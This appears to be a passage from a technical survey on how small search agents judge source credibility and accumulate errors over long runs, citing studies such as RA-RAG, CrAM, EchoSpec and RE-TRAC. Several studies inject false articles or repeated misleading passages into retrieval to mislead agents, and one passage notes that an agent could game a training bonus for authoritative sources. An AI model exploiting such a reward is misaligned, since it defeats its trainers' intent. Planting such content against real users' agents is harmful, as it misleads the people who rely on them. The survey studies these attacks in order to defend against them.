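The calculation assumes that the accuracy figures hold for this kind of question and that one of the two answers is right. The second assumption strongly affects the result. If there are ten possible wrong answers, and a mistaken page is equally likely to give any of them, mistaken pages will rarely agree, and the odds of A rise from 0.375 to 37.5. But real mistakes tend to cluster. Several writers could independently confuse the year a funicular railway opened with the year it was electrified, and all give 1911.

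### Outside ratings

The simplest way to get an accuracy figure for a source is to look it up. Many researchers use Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) used its ratings of about 8,000 domains, which run from "very high" to "very low". *WildSEEK* warns that the ratings cover only Western sources. They also apply to whole sites rather than individual pages. The railway company and the travel blog probably have no rating, because 8,000 domains are a tiny part of the web.

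Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure more than reputation in *SourceBench*. They collected 3,996 sources that 12 AI and search systems had returned for 100 queries. A language model then scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight metrics: relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, openness about ownership, author accountability, domain authority and clarity of layout.

Most of these metrics describe how useful or trustworthy a page looks, and only one is about accuracy. Even that one depends partly on citations, since a plausible page without evidence or links gets a 3. The railway company's history page probably cites nothing, so it would get a middling score even if it were completely accurate.

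The two audits rank three assistants in opposite orders:

| Assistant | SourceBench score, out of 100 | Credible share of rated sources, Vykopal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.1 | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 75.2% |
| Perplexity | 78.5 | 86.3% |

The studies used different questions, which may explain some of this. SourceBench includes shopping and general-knowledge queries, while Vykopal and colleagues asked assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, on topics such as health and the war in Ukraine. The studies may also have tested different versions of the assistants. Still, an assistant can evidently rank best or worst depending on how researchers define a good source.

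In the second audit, clearly bad sources made up only 0.7% to 2.3% of each assistant's rated citations, although GPT-4o's figure reached 4.6% on the war in Ukraine. These rates were probably low partly because the assistants could find articles debunking the claims chosen for the audit. Fact-checking sites accounted for between 16% and 35% of all citations.

Jin and colleagues also tested two DeepSeek models, one that reasons and one that doesn't, with two search tools, Gensee and Tavily. The model without reasoning got slightly better sources with Gensee than the reasoning model did with Tavily, scoring 76.0 to 75.8. Their conclusion that good search can replace reasoning goes too far, because the test scored the sources and not the answers, and the reasoning model did slightly worse with Gensee than with Tavily. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes Gensee.

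### Credible sources and true claims

A site's rating is an average over many claims. If a site is right 95% of the time, one claim in 20 is still wrong, and the mistakes may be mostly in minor details, such as the year a railway opened.

*WildSEEK* shows that a model can retrieve more credible sources than another and still answer less accurately. On factual questions, 77% of the informational sources that GPT-5.4 retrieved had high credibility ratings, compared with 63% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But Gemini scored higher for factual accuracy, at 0.916 to GPT-5.4's 0.896. Gemini was the only one of three models whose accuracy clearly improved with search, rising from 0.867 to 0.916. The researchers speculate that smaller models gain more from search, though Google hasn't published this model's size.

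A citation can also lead to a good page that doesn't support the claim. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) split the answers of nine search and research assistants into single statements and had a model check each statement against the page it cited. In GPT-5's deep research mode, 79% of citations supported their statements, compared with 31% in its ordinary web search.

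Such figures depend heavily on the method. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report that 97.5% of the relevant statements from Perplexity's deep research mode had no support in any listed source, whereas Vykopal and colleagues found support for 86% of the claims in Perplexity's ordinary answers. The two modes may differ, but probably not by that much. The judgments of the model that checked support in *DeepTRACE* correlated only moderately with those of human checkers (0.62).

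An agent therefore has to check both that a page is reliable and that it contains the claim. The second check is easier for a small model because it requires careful reading but no knowledge of publishers. All the assistants in these audits run on large or undisclosed models, so we don't know how often a small agent would cite the wrong page.

### Reliability from agreement

When nobody has rated a source, its record of agreeing with other sources can serve as a rating. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built a system called RA-RAG that estimates reliability before anyone asks it a question:

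1. The model answers a set of test questions using one source's documents at a time, so each source gets its own answers.
2. The sources vote on each question, and the system treats the winning answer as correct.
3. A source's reliability, w, is the share of its answers that match the winners.
4. The system gives each source the weight Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeats the vote until the weights settle.

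RA-RAG answers a question by consulting sources from most to least reliable until four have given a relevant answer, then taking a weighted vote.

The researchers tested this with nine artificial sources. Good sources were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10%, and each had documents for 60% of the questions. The table shows the percent accuracy of Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized model, on Natural Questions. In ordinary retrieval, the model reads the ten most relevant documents together, whatever their source.

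| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Equal votes | RA-RAG | True reliability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 4 | 45.8 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| 5 | 40.9 | 55.7 | 67.2 | 67.0 |
| 7 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

When only one source is bad, weighting sources by reliability adds nothing to a simple vote, so the whole gain comes from reading the sources separately and counting their answers. Weighting adds 23 points when seven sources are bad. RA-RAG estimates reliability well enough that knowing the true values would barely help.

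However, the test suits the method unusually well because each bad source picked its wrong answer at random from nine options, so any two rarely agreed. This resembles the earlier case with ten possible wrong answers, where agreement is strong evidence. If seven bad sources had copied the same mistakes, they would have won the early votes, and the system would have rated them as reliable.

Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on real sources, using GPT-4o mini and Google News. They estimated that one politician's claims were true 18% of the time (the true figure was 17%), another's 54% (61%), and those of a news account on X 66% (74%). These are good estimates, but each source had made between 104 and 388 claims that the system could check, far more than a travel blog with one page about railways would provide.

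The model may also answer from memory, so that a source gets credit or blame for something it doesn't contain. When Llama 3 8B received irrelevant documents, it should have answered "I don't know", but it did so only 51% of the time. A separate program that checked whether each answer followed from the documents raised this to 91%. In one test with mostly bad sources, the check improved final accuracy from 49.0% to 53.7%. A small model would probably need this check at least as much.

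Reading every source separately also takes many model calls. With 1,000 sources, having GPT-4o mini stop after four relevant ones cut the calls per question from 1,000 to about 9, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Accuracy also fell only slightly for Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, when it had up to nine sources.

### Making the model use a rating

Once a page has a rating, a system can drop it if the rating is too low, tell the model the rating, or reduce the page's influence inside the model. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared all three.

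The researchers' own method, CrAM, adjusts attention heads, the parts of a model that control how strongly it draws on each earlier word. It rescales the pages' ratings so that the lowest-rated page gets 0 and the highest-rated gets 1, then multiplies the attention each page receives by its rescaled rating. It does this only in the heads that contribute most to false answers. The researchers found these heads by turning down one at a time and measuring how much less likely the model became to give a wrong answer.

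For each question, the models received four passages from Wikipedia and one false article. GPT-3.5 wrote the false article and rated all five texts. The table shows exact-match scores on Natural Questions. The last column gives the scores without the false article, which is what a perfect filter would achieve.

| Model | Ratings ignored | Rating in the prompt | Low-rated pages dropped | CrAM | No false article |
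|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 10.5 | 12.5 | 21.6 | 23.1 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 16.0 | 24.2 | 26.6 | 30.7 | 33.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 11.9 | 11.2 | 23.7 | 25.1 | 28.9 |

A single false article cut every score by more than half. Dropping low-rated pages recovered about two thirds of the loss, and CrAM added another 1.4 to 4.1 points. Putting the ratings in the prompt helped Llama 3 but did little or nothing for the other two models. This fits the earlier finding that models can often identify the better source but don't use that assessment when answering.

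Deng and colleagues emphasize gains of more than 20 points, which come from a test with perfect ratings. But with perfect ratings, a program could simply delete the false article. Compared with deletion, CrAM scored from 2.6 points lower to 4.7 points higher across the three models and two sets of questions. It probably scored higher in some cases because the false articles often explicitly denied the correct answer, for example by stating that the first Nobel Prize in Physics went to Einstein and not to Roentgen. A model that gives little weight to such an article can still get the right name from it.

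Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from knowing which page is false. The obvious approach for a small agent is to have the surrounding program remove the worst pages before the model reads them. This is safer than CrAM in one respect, because CrAM gives the lowest-rated page a weight of zero even when all the pages are good. But the program may delete the only page with the answer. Every model in this test had at least 7 billion parameters.

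The search engine can also use ratings when it ranks pages. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplied each page's relevance score by a number for its type of source, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.50 for a blog and 0.35 for an unknown source. On ten health questions, the share of top-five results that were relevant rose from 48% to 72%. But the number of deliberately misleading pages among those 50 results fell only from 16 to 14, even though every misleading page had a low-rated label.

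The test used only 120 documents and didn't measure answers. The researchers chose the numbers for each type of source using their own judgment. With these numbers, a system that didn't recognize the railway company's website would rate it below the travel blog.

A separate checking step has shown little benefit so far. In a small experiment, *ConflictScore* (2026) had a model assess how trustworthy the retrieved documents were before gpt-oss-20B rewrote its answers to TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The score rose from 85.03 to 85.19, or about one more correct answer per 600 questions. The step might help more when the documents are worse.

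### Do small models respond sensibly to ratings?

*Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (Su, Yang and Zhang, 2026) tested models with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model received a claim and several pieces of evidence with labels such as "high" or "low" trust. It had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. It also had to state its confidence and whether to search further. The researchers then swapped the high and low labels without changing the evidence.

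The models nearly always responded in the right direction. When the labels got worse, their confidence fell and they requested more searches, and better labels had the opposite effect. These changes were modest. For a Qwen3-4B model trained to check facts, worse labels lowered average confidence by 7.3 points and raised the share of requests for more evidence by 6.7 points.

The swap also changed some verdicts that the model was confident in: 7.6% for the untrained Qwen3-4B, 10.5% for the untrained Qwen3-8B, and 20.3% for Veri-R1, a 3-billion-parameter fact-checker. Su and colleagues count all of these changes as errors because they want the text alone to decide the verdict. That is too strict when sources conflict. In the calculation with answers A and B, for example, lowering the better page's accuracy from 90% to 70% should change the answer.

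Other changes are harder to defend. About three quarters of the trained 4-billion-parameter model's reversals, from "supports" to "refutes" or the other way around, happened when all the high-trust sources lost that status together. This weakens the evidence, but the evidence usually still favors the same answer.

The training data may have encouraged this, because every training claim with a low-trust source was false. A model could therefore learn to treat the label itself as evidence against a claim. To counter this, the researchers trained the models on each claim twice, once with the labels swapped, and rewarded them for giving the same verdict both times. This reduced the share of changed verdicts by 7% to 35% in four of six tests of the 4-billion-parameter model, without making it less accurate. It had no detectable effect on the 8-billion-parameter model.

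### Training an agent to look past copies

Rating sources doesn't help if the agent never finds the right page. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) tested agents with 3 to 32 billion parameters on multi-hop questions about Wikipedia. The researchers added short passages that repeated one false answer in different words, without evidence, and left the page with the true answer in place. Eight such passages overturned 62.5% of the answers that Qwen2.5-3B had got right. The figures for the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters were 61% and 63%, so the larger models were misled about as often.

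Much of the damage happened during the search. The copies filled the top results, and the agents stopped early. With eight copies, Qwen2.5-7B retrieved the true page in only 20.1% of its runs on questions it had previously answered correctly. It gave the false answer 30.8% of the time when it had retrieved the page and 69.7% of the time when it hadn't. Its overall rate of false answers on these questions is the average of the two figures, weighted by how often it did and didn't retrieve the page:

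0.799 × 0.697 + 0.201 × 0.308 ≈ 0.62.

If the agent had always found the true page and otherwise behaved the same way, this would have fallen to about 31%. That estimate may be a little optimistic, because the questions on which it found the page were probably easier. Even so, a filter or weighted vote can't recover a page the agent never retrieved.

Yang and colleagues therefore trained agents to keep searching. First, a 32-billion-parameter model produced example searches using hints about which pages to find, and the agents learned to imitate those searches without the hints. Then, in reinforcement learning, the agents received the full reward for a correct answer if they had retrieved the true page, and a smaller reward if they hadn't. They received a penalty for a wrong answer, and a bonus for finding the right pages even if the answer was wrong.

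In some training examples, the copies repeated the true answer in the same wording, so the agents couldn't learn to treat every repeated claim as false. They had to look for the original page.

After training, eight copies misled Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B only 29% to 31% of the time. Seven earlier search agents did 30 to 44 points worse than the trained Qwen2.5-7B. The improvement also held with two search engines not used in training.

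This is the largest measured gain for a small model among these methods, but some of it probably comes from declining to answer rather than from answering correctly, because the trained agents still reached the true page in only 26% to 27% of runs with eight copies. The test also used the same kind of attack as the training. On the real web, copies often come with invented evidence, and there may be no single page that settles the question.

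*ToE* (2026) describes a claim-checking agent that gets a bonus of 0.1 in its training reward for finding an authoritative source. The agent can search Wikipedia, academic papers, social media or fact-checking sites, or look specifically for counter-evidence. The bonus could backfire, because the agent can earn it by finding a famous site that doesn't settle the question.

### An experiment that would settle the question

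A limited search found no experiment that changes only the quality of source assessment in a small search agent. Su and colleagues come closest, because they changed only the labels and tested models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, but the models' search requests were never carried out. The agents in *EchoSpec* did search, but their training simultaneously changed how they searched, read and declined to answer.

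A direct test could use one trained agent with 4 billion parameters, such as LiteResearcher, and a fixed collection of real pages that contradict each other on questions with known answers. The agent would try the same questions under five conditions:

- the pages have no publisher names or ratings;
- the pages have publisher names, and the agent judges them for itself;
- the pages have outside ratings, such as those from Media Bias/Fact Check;
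- the pages have accurate ratings, calculated from how often each publisher is right on other questions;
- the pages have those accurate ratings, shuffled at random among the publishers.

Comparing the agent's results with accurate ratings to its results with no source information would show roughly how much source assessment can add. Its results with publisher names alone would show how much of that gain the agent can achieve from its own knowledge. Shuffled ratings are needed as a control because any rating, even a meaningless one, might make the agent more careful.

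The researchers should run the whole test twice. In one version, the agent would receive the same pages under every condition, so the ratings could affect only how it weighs them. In the other, it could search again after seeing a poor rating. The *EchoSpec* results suggest that ratings would help more in the second version. Repeating the test with a 30-billion-parameter agent would show whether small models benefit more from ratings, as they should if they know less about publishers.

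If accuracy is near 50% and each condition uses different questions, the test would need about 1,600 questions per condition to have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference. Using the same questions in every condition would reduce that number. All of the questions should involve conflicting sources, because a rating can't help much when every page gives the same answer.

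## Do errors build up over many steps?

An agent can be good at searching, reading and weighing sources and still fail, because a hard question requires all three many times. Suppose a question takes n steps, every step must be right, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The agent then succeeds with probability pⁿ. Over 20 steps, it succeeds 36% of the time if p = 0.95 and 82% of the time if p = 0.99.

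Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this to find H, the number of steps at which the chance of a perfect run falls to s:

H = ln s / ln p.

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 14 steps without an error. At 99% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 69 steps. A small model that is only slightly less accurate at each step could therefore fall far behind a larger one on questions that take many steps.

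Repairing mistakes helps a lot. If an agent fixes 60% of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises from 0.95 to 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.98, and it gets through 20 steps 67% of the time. But 60% is probably too high for a model without special training. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) had the mid-sized Qwen3-8B carry out long tasks with software tools while a larger model marked its mistakes. Qwen3-8B went wrong in 19.5% of its steps and later fixed only 18.7% of those mistakes. The table shows how often an agent would get through 20 steps at each repair rate.

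| Step accuracy | No repair | 18.7% repaired | 60% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 18% | 44% |
| 95% | 36% | 44% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% | 85% | 92% |

### Where the formula breaks down

If every step had to succeed, each with an independent 95% chance, a 140-step run would succeed less than once in a thousand tries. Yet LiteResearcher took 140 steps to find Melissa Marr, and other agents complete runs of similar length.

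Most of the steps in that run could fail without making the final answer less likely to be right. Ruling out 20 wrong authors, for example, only took time. With steps like these, more attempts make success more likely. If each search has a probability q of finding the right page, the probability that at least one of m searches finds it is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. Even if q is only 5%, the 35 searches in the Marr run would find the page 83% of the time.

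Other steps do have to be right, because later steps depend on them. If an agent looking for the funicular railway settles on the wrong home town for the composer, all its later searches will be useless, however careful they are. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) sorted failed runs by the earliest stage at which they could no longer recover. On BrowseComp, about 78% had reached that point while the agent was still choosing a direction. This way of sorting favors early stages somewhat, but BrowseComp does seem to offer many wrong directions. When agents tried the same BrowseComp question independently, the similarity of their queries fell from 0.53 in the first round to 0.16 in the third. On GAIA and FRAMES, it was still above 0.54 in the third round.

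*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that skipped checks and fixation on an early candidate are less common than some other faults, but that runs containing them are more likely to fail. Other runs fail without any visible mistake. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) traces each failure to the earliest step that caused it, and adds two categories for these runs. One is for agents that made no detectable errors and then invented an answer, and the other is for agents that searched soundly and found nothing.

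The formula also assumes that all steps are equally hard, but *LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning tasks without tools, found that errors are concentrated on a few hard steps. This can make the success rate lower than the formula predicts. Suppose 18 of 20 steps are certain to succeed and the other two succeed half the time. The average step accuracy is still 95%, but the agent gets through all 20 steps only 25% of the time. Differences between questions can make the success rate higher than predicted. If p is 1 on half the questions and 0.9 on the other half, the average is again 95%, but the agent succeeds 56% of the time. Average step accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict how often an agent will reach the right answer.

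### Long tasks with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to measure how errors build up when no planning or stored knowledge is required. The prompt contains a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model has to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion.

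Without reasoning first, every model except the two smallest was nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted longer, although the task didn't require their extra knowledge. The models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. They made errors when they had to do both while keeping a running total.

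Accuracy fell as the run went on, so p was not constant. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the drop wasn't just one mistake carried forward. To find the cause, they rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were right, the models did worse than on the first turn, so the length of the text lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers increased.

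The researchers call this self-conditioning. Because a language model predicts likely text, it may follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Larger models handled long text better, and those with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100 when the record contained no errors. But their own earlier errors still made larger models more likely to make new ones.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. This is encouraging for LiteResearcher, which started as a Qwen3 reasoning model, but the experiment differed from its work in two ways. First, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers while reasoning, presumably because they could work out the total again from the words in the prompt. A search agent often can't rebuild an earlier conclusion without reopening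 the pages. Second, the experiment removed the models' earlier reasoning from the record, which may have helped, while LiteResearcher's record keeps it. Asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step, with that reasoning left in the record, did not remove the effect.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of agents on more realistic tasks and judged that about 20% of the GAIA failures resembled self-conditioning, in that the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. The estimate is rough, since an agent may also repeat a useless search because it can't generate a better one.

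A later experiment shows that some kinds of record-keeping fail much sooner than others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one at a time. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If it had seen the code before, it had to flag a duplicate instead. The model answered without reasoning first. In some runs, Serval inserted extra text before each record.

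| Text inserted before each record | Runs in which the count went wrong | Chance per step of a first duplicate error | Error rate in copying and adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Irrelevant text | 20 of 20 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| List of codes seen so far | 20 of 20 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| The rules again | 6 of 8 | 14% | 0.7% |

The inserted text hardly affected work on the current record, but it made the count wrong. Even the list of codes, which made duplicates easier to spot, led to a wrong count in every run. Each search similarly inserts a block of text, much of it irrelevant, between a search agent's decisions, so the agent might lose track of which clues it has checked while still reading each page well.

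Serval also tested whether the model would notice a wrong count. Around step 100, he added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When every later message included the right count, all 20 runs recovered within two steps. Nobody can supply a search agent with the right answer, but the program running the agent could keep an exact list of the pages it has opened and the queries it has tried.

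The smaller Qwen3-4B sometimes miscounted even without inserted text. In preliminary tests of ten runs per model, half of its runs had failed by about step 32, compared with step 148 for the 8-billion-parameter model, 173 for the 14-billion and 101 for the 32-billion.

### When the context window fills up

LiteResearcher's context window holds 128,000 tokens. A run with 82 searches and page visits, like the search for Marr, would leave an average of about 1,560 tokens for each result and the reasoning around it. Qu and colleagues report that BrowseComp questions often use up the window.

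LiteResearcher deals with this problem by compressing the record when it reaches 64,000 tokens. A separate model reduces each earlier search or page visit to one sentence, and the agent continues from those summaries. With half the context window and the summaries, the agent scored 27.5% on BrowseComp, compared with 20.3% with the full window and the original text. On the Chinese version, compression raised the score from 28.4% to 32.5%.

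Compression may do more than keep LiteResearcher from running out of space. The runs it learned to imitate averaged 12,400 tokens, and its reinforcement learning allowed at most 48,000 tokens per run. It never trained with a nearly full window, and compression keeps it closer to the lengths it trained on. Shortening the record could also help by removing old mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 stayed accurate for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, though this works only if the latest answer contains everything needed for the next one.

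A compressed record, like a page summary, may keep a false claim but lose the signs that it is wrong. Serval's altered count shows how long such an error can last.

### Starting again with a summary

RE-TRAC goes further and restarts the whole search. Zhu and colleagues developed it after studying runs that ended in wrong answers on BrowseComp. In 93.0% of GLM-4.7's failures, 92.7% of DeepSeek V3.2's and 83.4% of Tongyi DeepResearch's, the agent planned a line of search but never followed it. The researchers think the agents forget their plans as the record grows. However, they give no figure for successful runs. Those might also contain many unused plans, since an agent stops once it has an answer.

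The method works as follows:

1. The agent works on the question in the ordinary way and gives an answer.
2. The same model condenses the run into a structured summary. It lists the current answer, the facts found and their sources, the conclusions drawn from them, which sources it has verified, and what is still uncertain or untried.
3. The agent starts again with this summary in place of the old record.
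4. It searches further. Its instructions tell it to judge for itself whether the summary is useful, and to look in new directions.
5. The model updates the summary from the new run, and the cycle repeats for up to eight rounds. The last round's answer is the final one.

The team added the instruction in the fourth step because early versions relied too much on the summary and kept following the same path. With OpenAI's o3, the instruction raised the score after eight rounds from 68.9% to 71.7%, or about eight more correct answers out of 300. Some of this gain may be chance, since o3 scored 69.8% in another of the team's tests of the method. Most of the benefit from extra rounds came early, with the second round adding 7 points and the eighth adding 0.7.

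RE-TRAC's 4-billion-parameter agent scored 2.7% on BrowseComp before training and 30.0% after, with eight rounds both times, so the method is of little use to a small model that hasn't learned to search. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare the small agent's scores with one round and with eight, so it isn't clear how much of the 30.0% comes from starting again.

### When voting helps

An agent can also try each step several times and take the most common result. If each try is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of three tries is right 99.3% of the time. The agent would then complete 20 steps without an error 86% of the time instead of 36%, using about three times as much computation.

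Voting of this kind can support very long runs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The system sampled answers for each move until one had enough votes. The vast majority of moves needed only a few votes, though a few needed many more. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) used voting on small pieces of arithmetic to carry out MD5, a procedure that turns a text into a short code, through 196 dependent tool calls. A system needs to be right at least 99.6% of the time on each call to have even a 50% chance of getting through that many.

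These tasks suit voting because each step has one correct result and follows a known procedure. A search has no fixed list of steps, and repeated attempts often make the same error. If every attempt at the funicular question opens the travel blog first, they may all give 1911 as the answer. Voting can also lower accuracy on a hard step. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time and all the wrong attempts give the same answer, a majority of three is right 35% of the time. Voting may therefore help least on the few hard steps that cause most of the failures.

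Sinha and colleagues found that voting on each turn improved the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 only slightly, and less than step-by-step reasoning of the same length. One likely reason is that every vote was based on the same record of earlier answers, including its mistakes.

When Zhu and colleagues compared majority voting with RE-TRAC, they also tested two methods in which the model rated its confidence in each of its eight answers. The table shows accuracy in percent on 300 BrowseComp questions.

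| Model | One attempt | Majority vote | Vote weighted by confidence | Most confident answer | RE-TRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 25.7 | 34.0 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 46.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 37.7 | 41.7 | 48.0 | 42.3 | 60.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 45.3 | 55.7 | 57.0 | 55.0 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 48.3 | 61.7 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 66.6 |
| o3 | 54.9 | 64.3 | 69.0 | 68.0 | 69.8 |

Weighting votes by confidence did nearly as well as RE-TRAC for the three OpenAI models, but much worse for GLM-4.7, whose confidence apparently didn't predict well whether it was right. With o3, RE-TRAC also used about half the tokens and tool calls of the other methods, because later rounds didn't repeat earlier searches. None of these models is small, but a small one that judges its own answers as badly as GLM-4.7 would have more to gain from building on its earlier attempts than from voting.

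### Checking an answer against the clues

Simply asking a model to check its own work is not very effective. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total before each new turn. This helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, likewise concludes that self-correction without outside feedback doesn't reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that models get worse at finding the first mistake as runs get longer, and that this generally affects smaller open models more than leading ones.

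A search agent has an advantage here because it can look for new evidence. In the Marr run, LiteResearcher spent the last 27 of its 140 steps checking whether Marr fit the remaining clues.

Such a check can work better if it allows one clue to go unconfirmed. Suppose a question has six clues, and the agent confirms each one 95% of the time when the candidate is right. If the agent requires all six, it will reject the right candidate 26% of the time, because of the same pⁿ problem (0.95⁶ is only 0.74). If it requires at least five, it will reject the right candidate only 3% of the time, and a wrong candidate with a 20% chance of fitting each clue will still pass just 0.16% of the time. LiteResearcher was therefore sensible to accept Marr with one clue only partly confirmed. This calculation assumes that the clues are independent. It also slightly understates how often wrong candidates pass,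 since an agent usually finds a candidate by searching for one of the clues.

An agent can also check calculations. In one of LiteResearcher's published runs, the agent needed the number of days between China's first Olympic gold medal in rowing and the release of a film. An online calculator appeared to give 2,983. The agent counted the days itself, got 2,965, and correctly rejected the calculator's figure. Its working included the false sum "14+30+29=43", although 43 was the number it needed. A run can evidently contain a mistake and still reach the right answer.

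Training can also teach an agent to recover from mistakes. Li and Cai compared runs that began the same way but ended differently, and looked for loops within single runs. A stronger model wrote a hint about what to reconsider, and the agent resumed from a saved point with the hint in view. Li and Cai removed the hint from the new run before training the agent on it, so that the agent would learn to recover without one. They report better average results than existing training methods on two sets of tool-use tasks, neither of which involves open web search.

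### Abstaining or asking a larger model

An agent that can't repair a mistake can still decline to answer. This makes its remaining answers more reliable, but how much more depends on how well it can tell when it's wrong. Suppose an agent gets 30 out of 100 questions right, about the best that small agents manage on BrowseComp. Even if it withholds 60% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, it will give 27 right answers and 28 wrong ones.

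Small models are poor at predicting their own failures unless they get help. In *RPRA*, Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict whether a judge model would grade their answer "great", "ok" or "bad" before they answered the question. The questions covered medicine, general facts, contest mathematics, programming and university subjects. Smaller models typically did no better than random guessing.

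Training on past grades raised the accuracy of these predictions by 52 points for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 24 points for one with 3 billion and 7 points for one with 8 billion, but it didn't help MobileLLM, which has 0.9 billion. Giving a model a "report card" with its usual grade on each kind of question also helped. This required no training, but the model had to read more text each time.

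These gains may be less useful than they look. A model that nearly always fails at contest mathematics can predict its grades well by answering "bad" every time. Such predictions identify the subjects it is bad at, but not the individual questions it will get wrong. A search agent needs predictions for individual questions, because BrowseComp questions are all much alike. Ashley and colleagues also tested only single questions without search, and did not build a system that passes questions on.

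If a small agent could tell exactly which questions it had failed, it could send only those to a larger model. On GAIA, where the best small agents get about 70% right, it would send about 30% of the questions. On BrowseComp it would send about 70%, so it would save much less. The larger model wouldn't solve all of those. With RE-TRAC, GLM-4.7 scored 60.7% on BrowseComp and the small agent scored 30.0%. If GLM-4.7 solved every question the small agent solved, it would get about 44% of the remaining ones right.

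The small agent can also hand over just part of the work to a larger model. In RE-TRAC, the small agent's score rose by 8.5 points when GLM-4.7 wrote its summaries. With eight rounds, this takes seven calls to the larger model per question. But GLM-4.7 has to read a whole run each time, which reduces the saving. It also means that everything the agent has read is sent to someone else's computer, unless the user hosts the larger model too.
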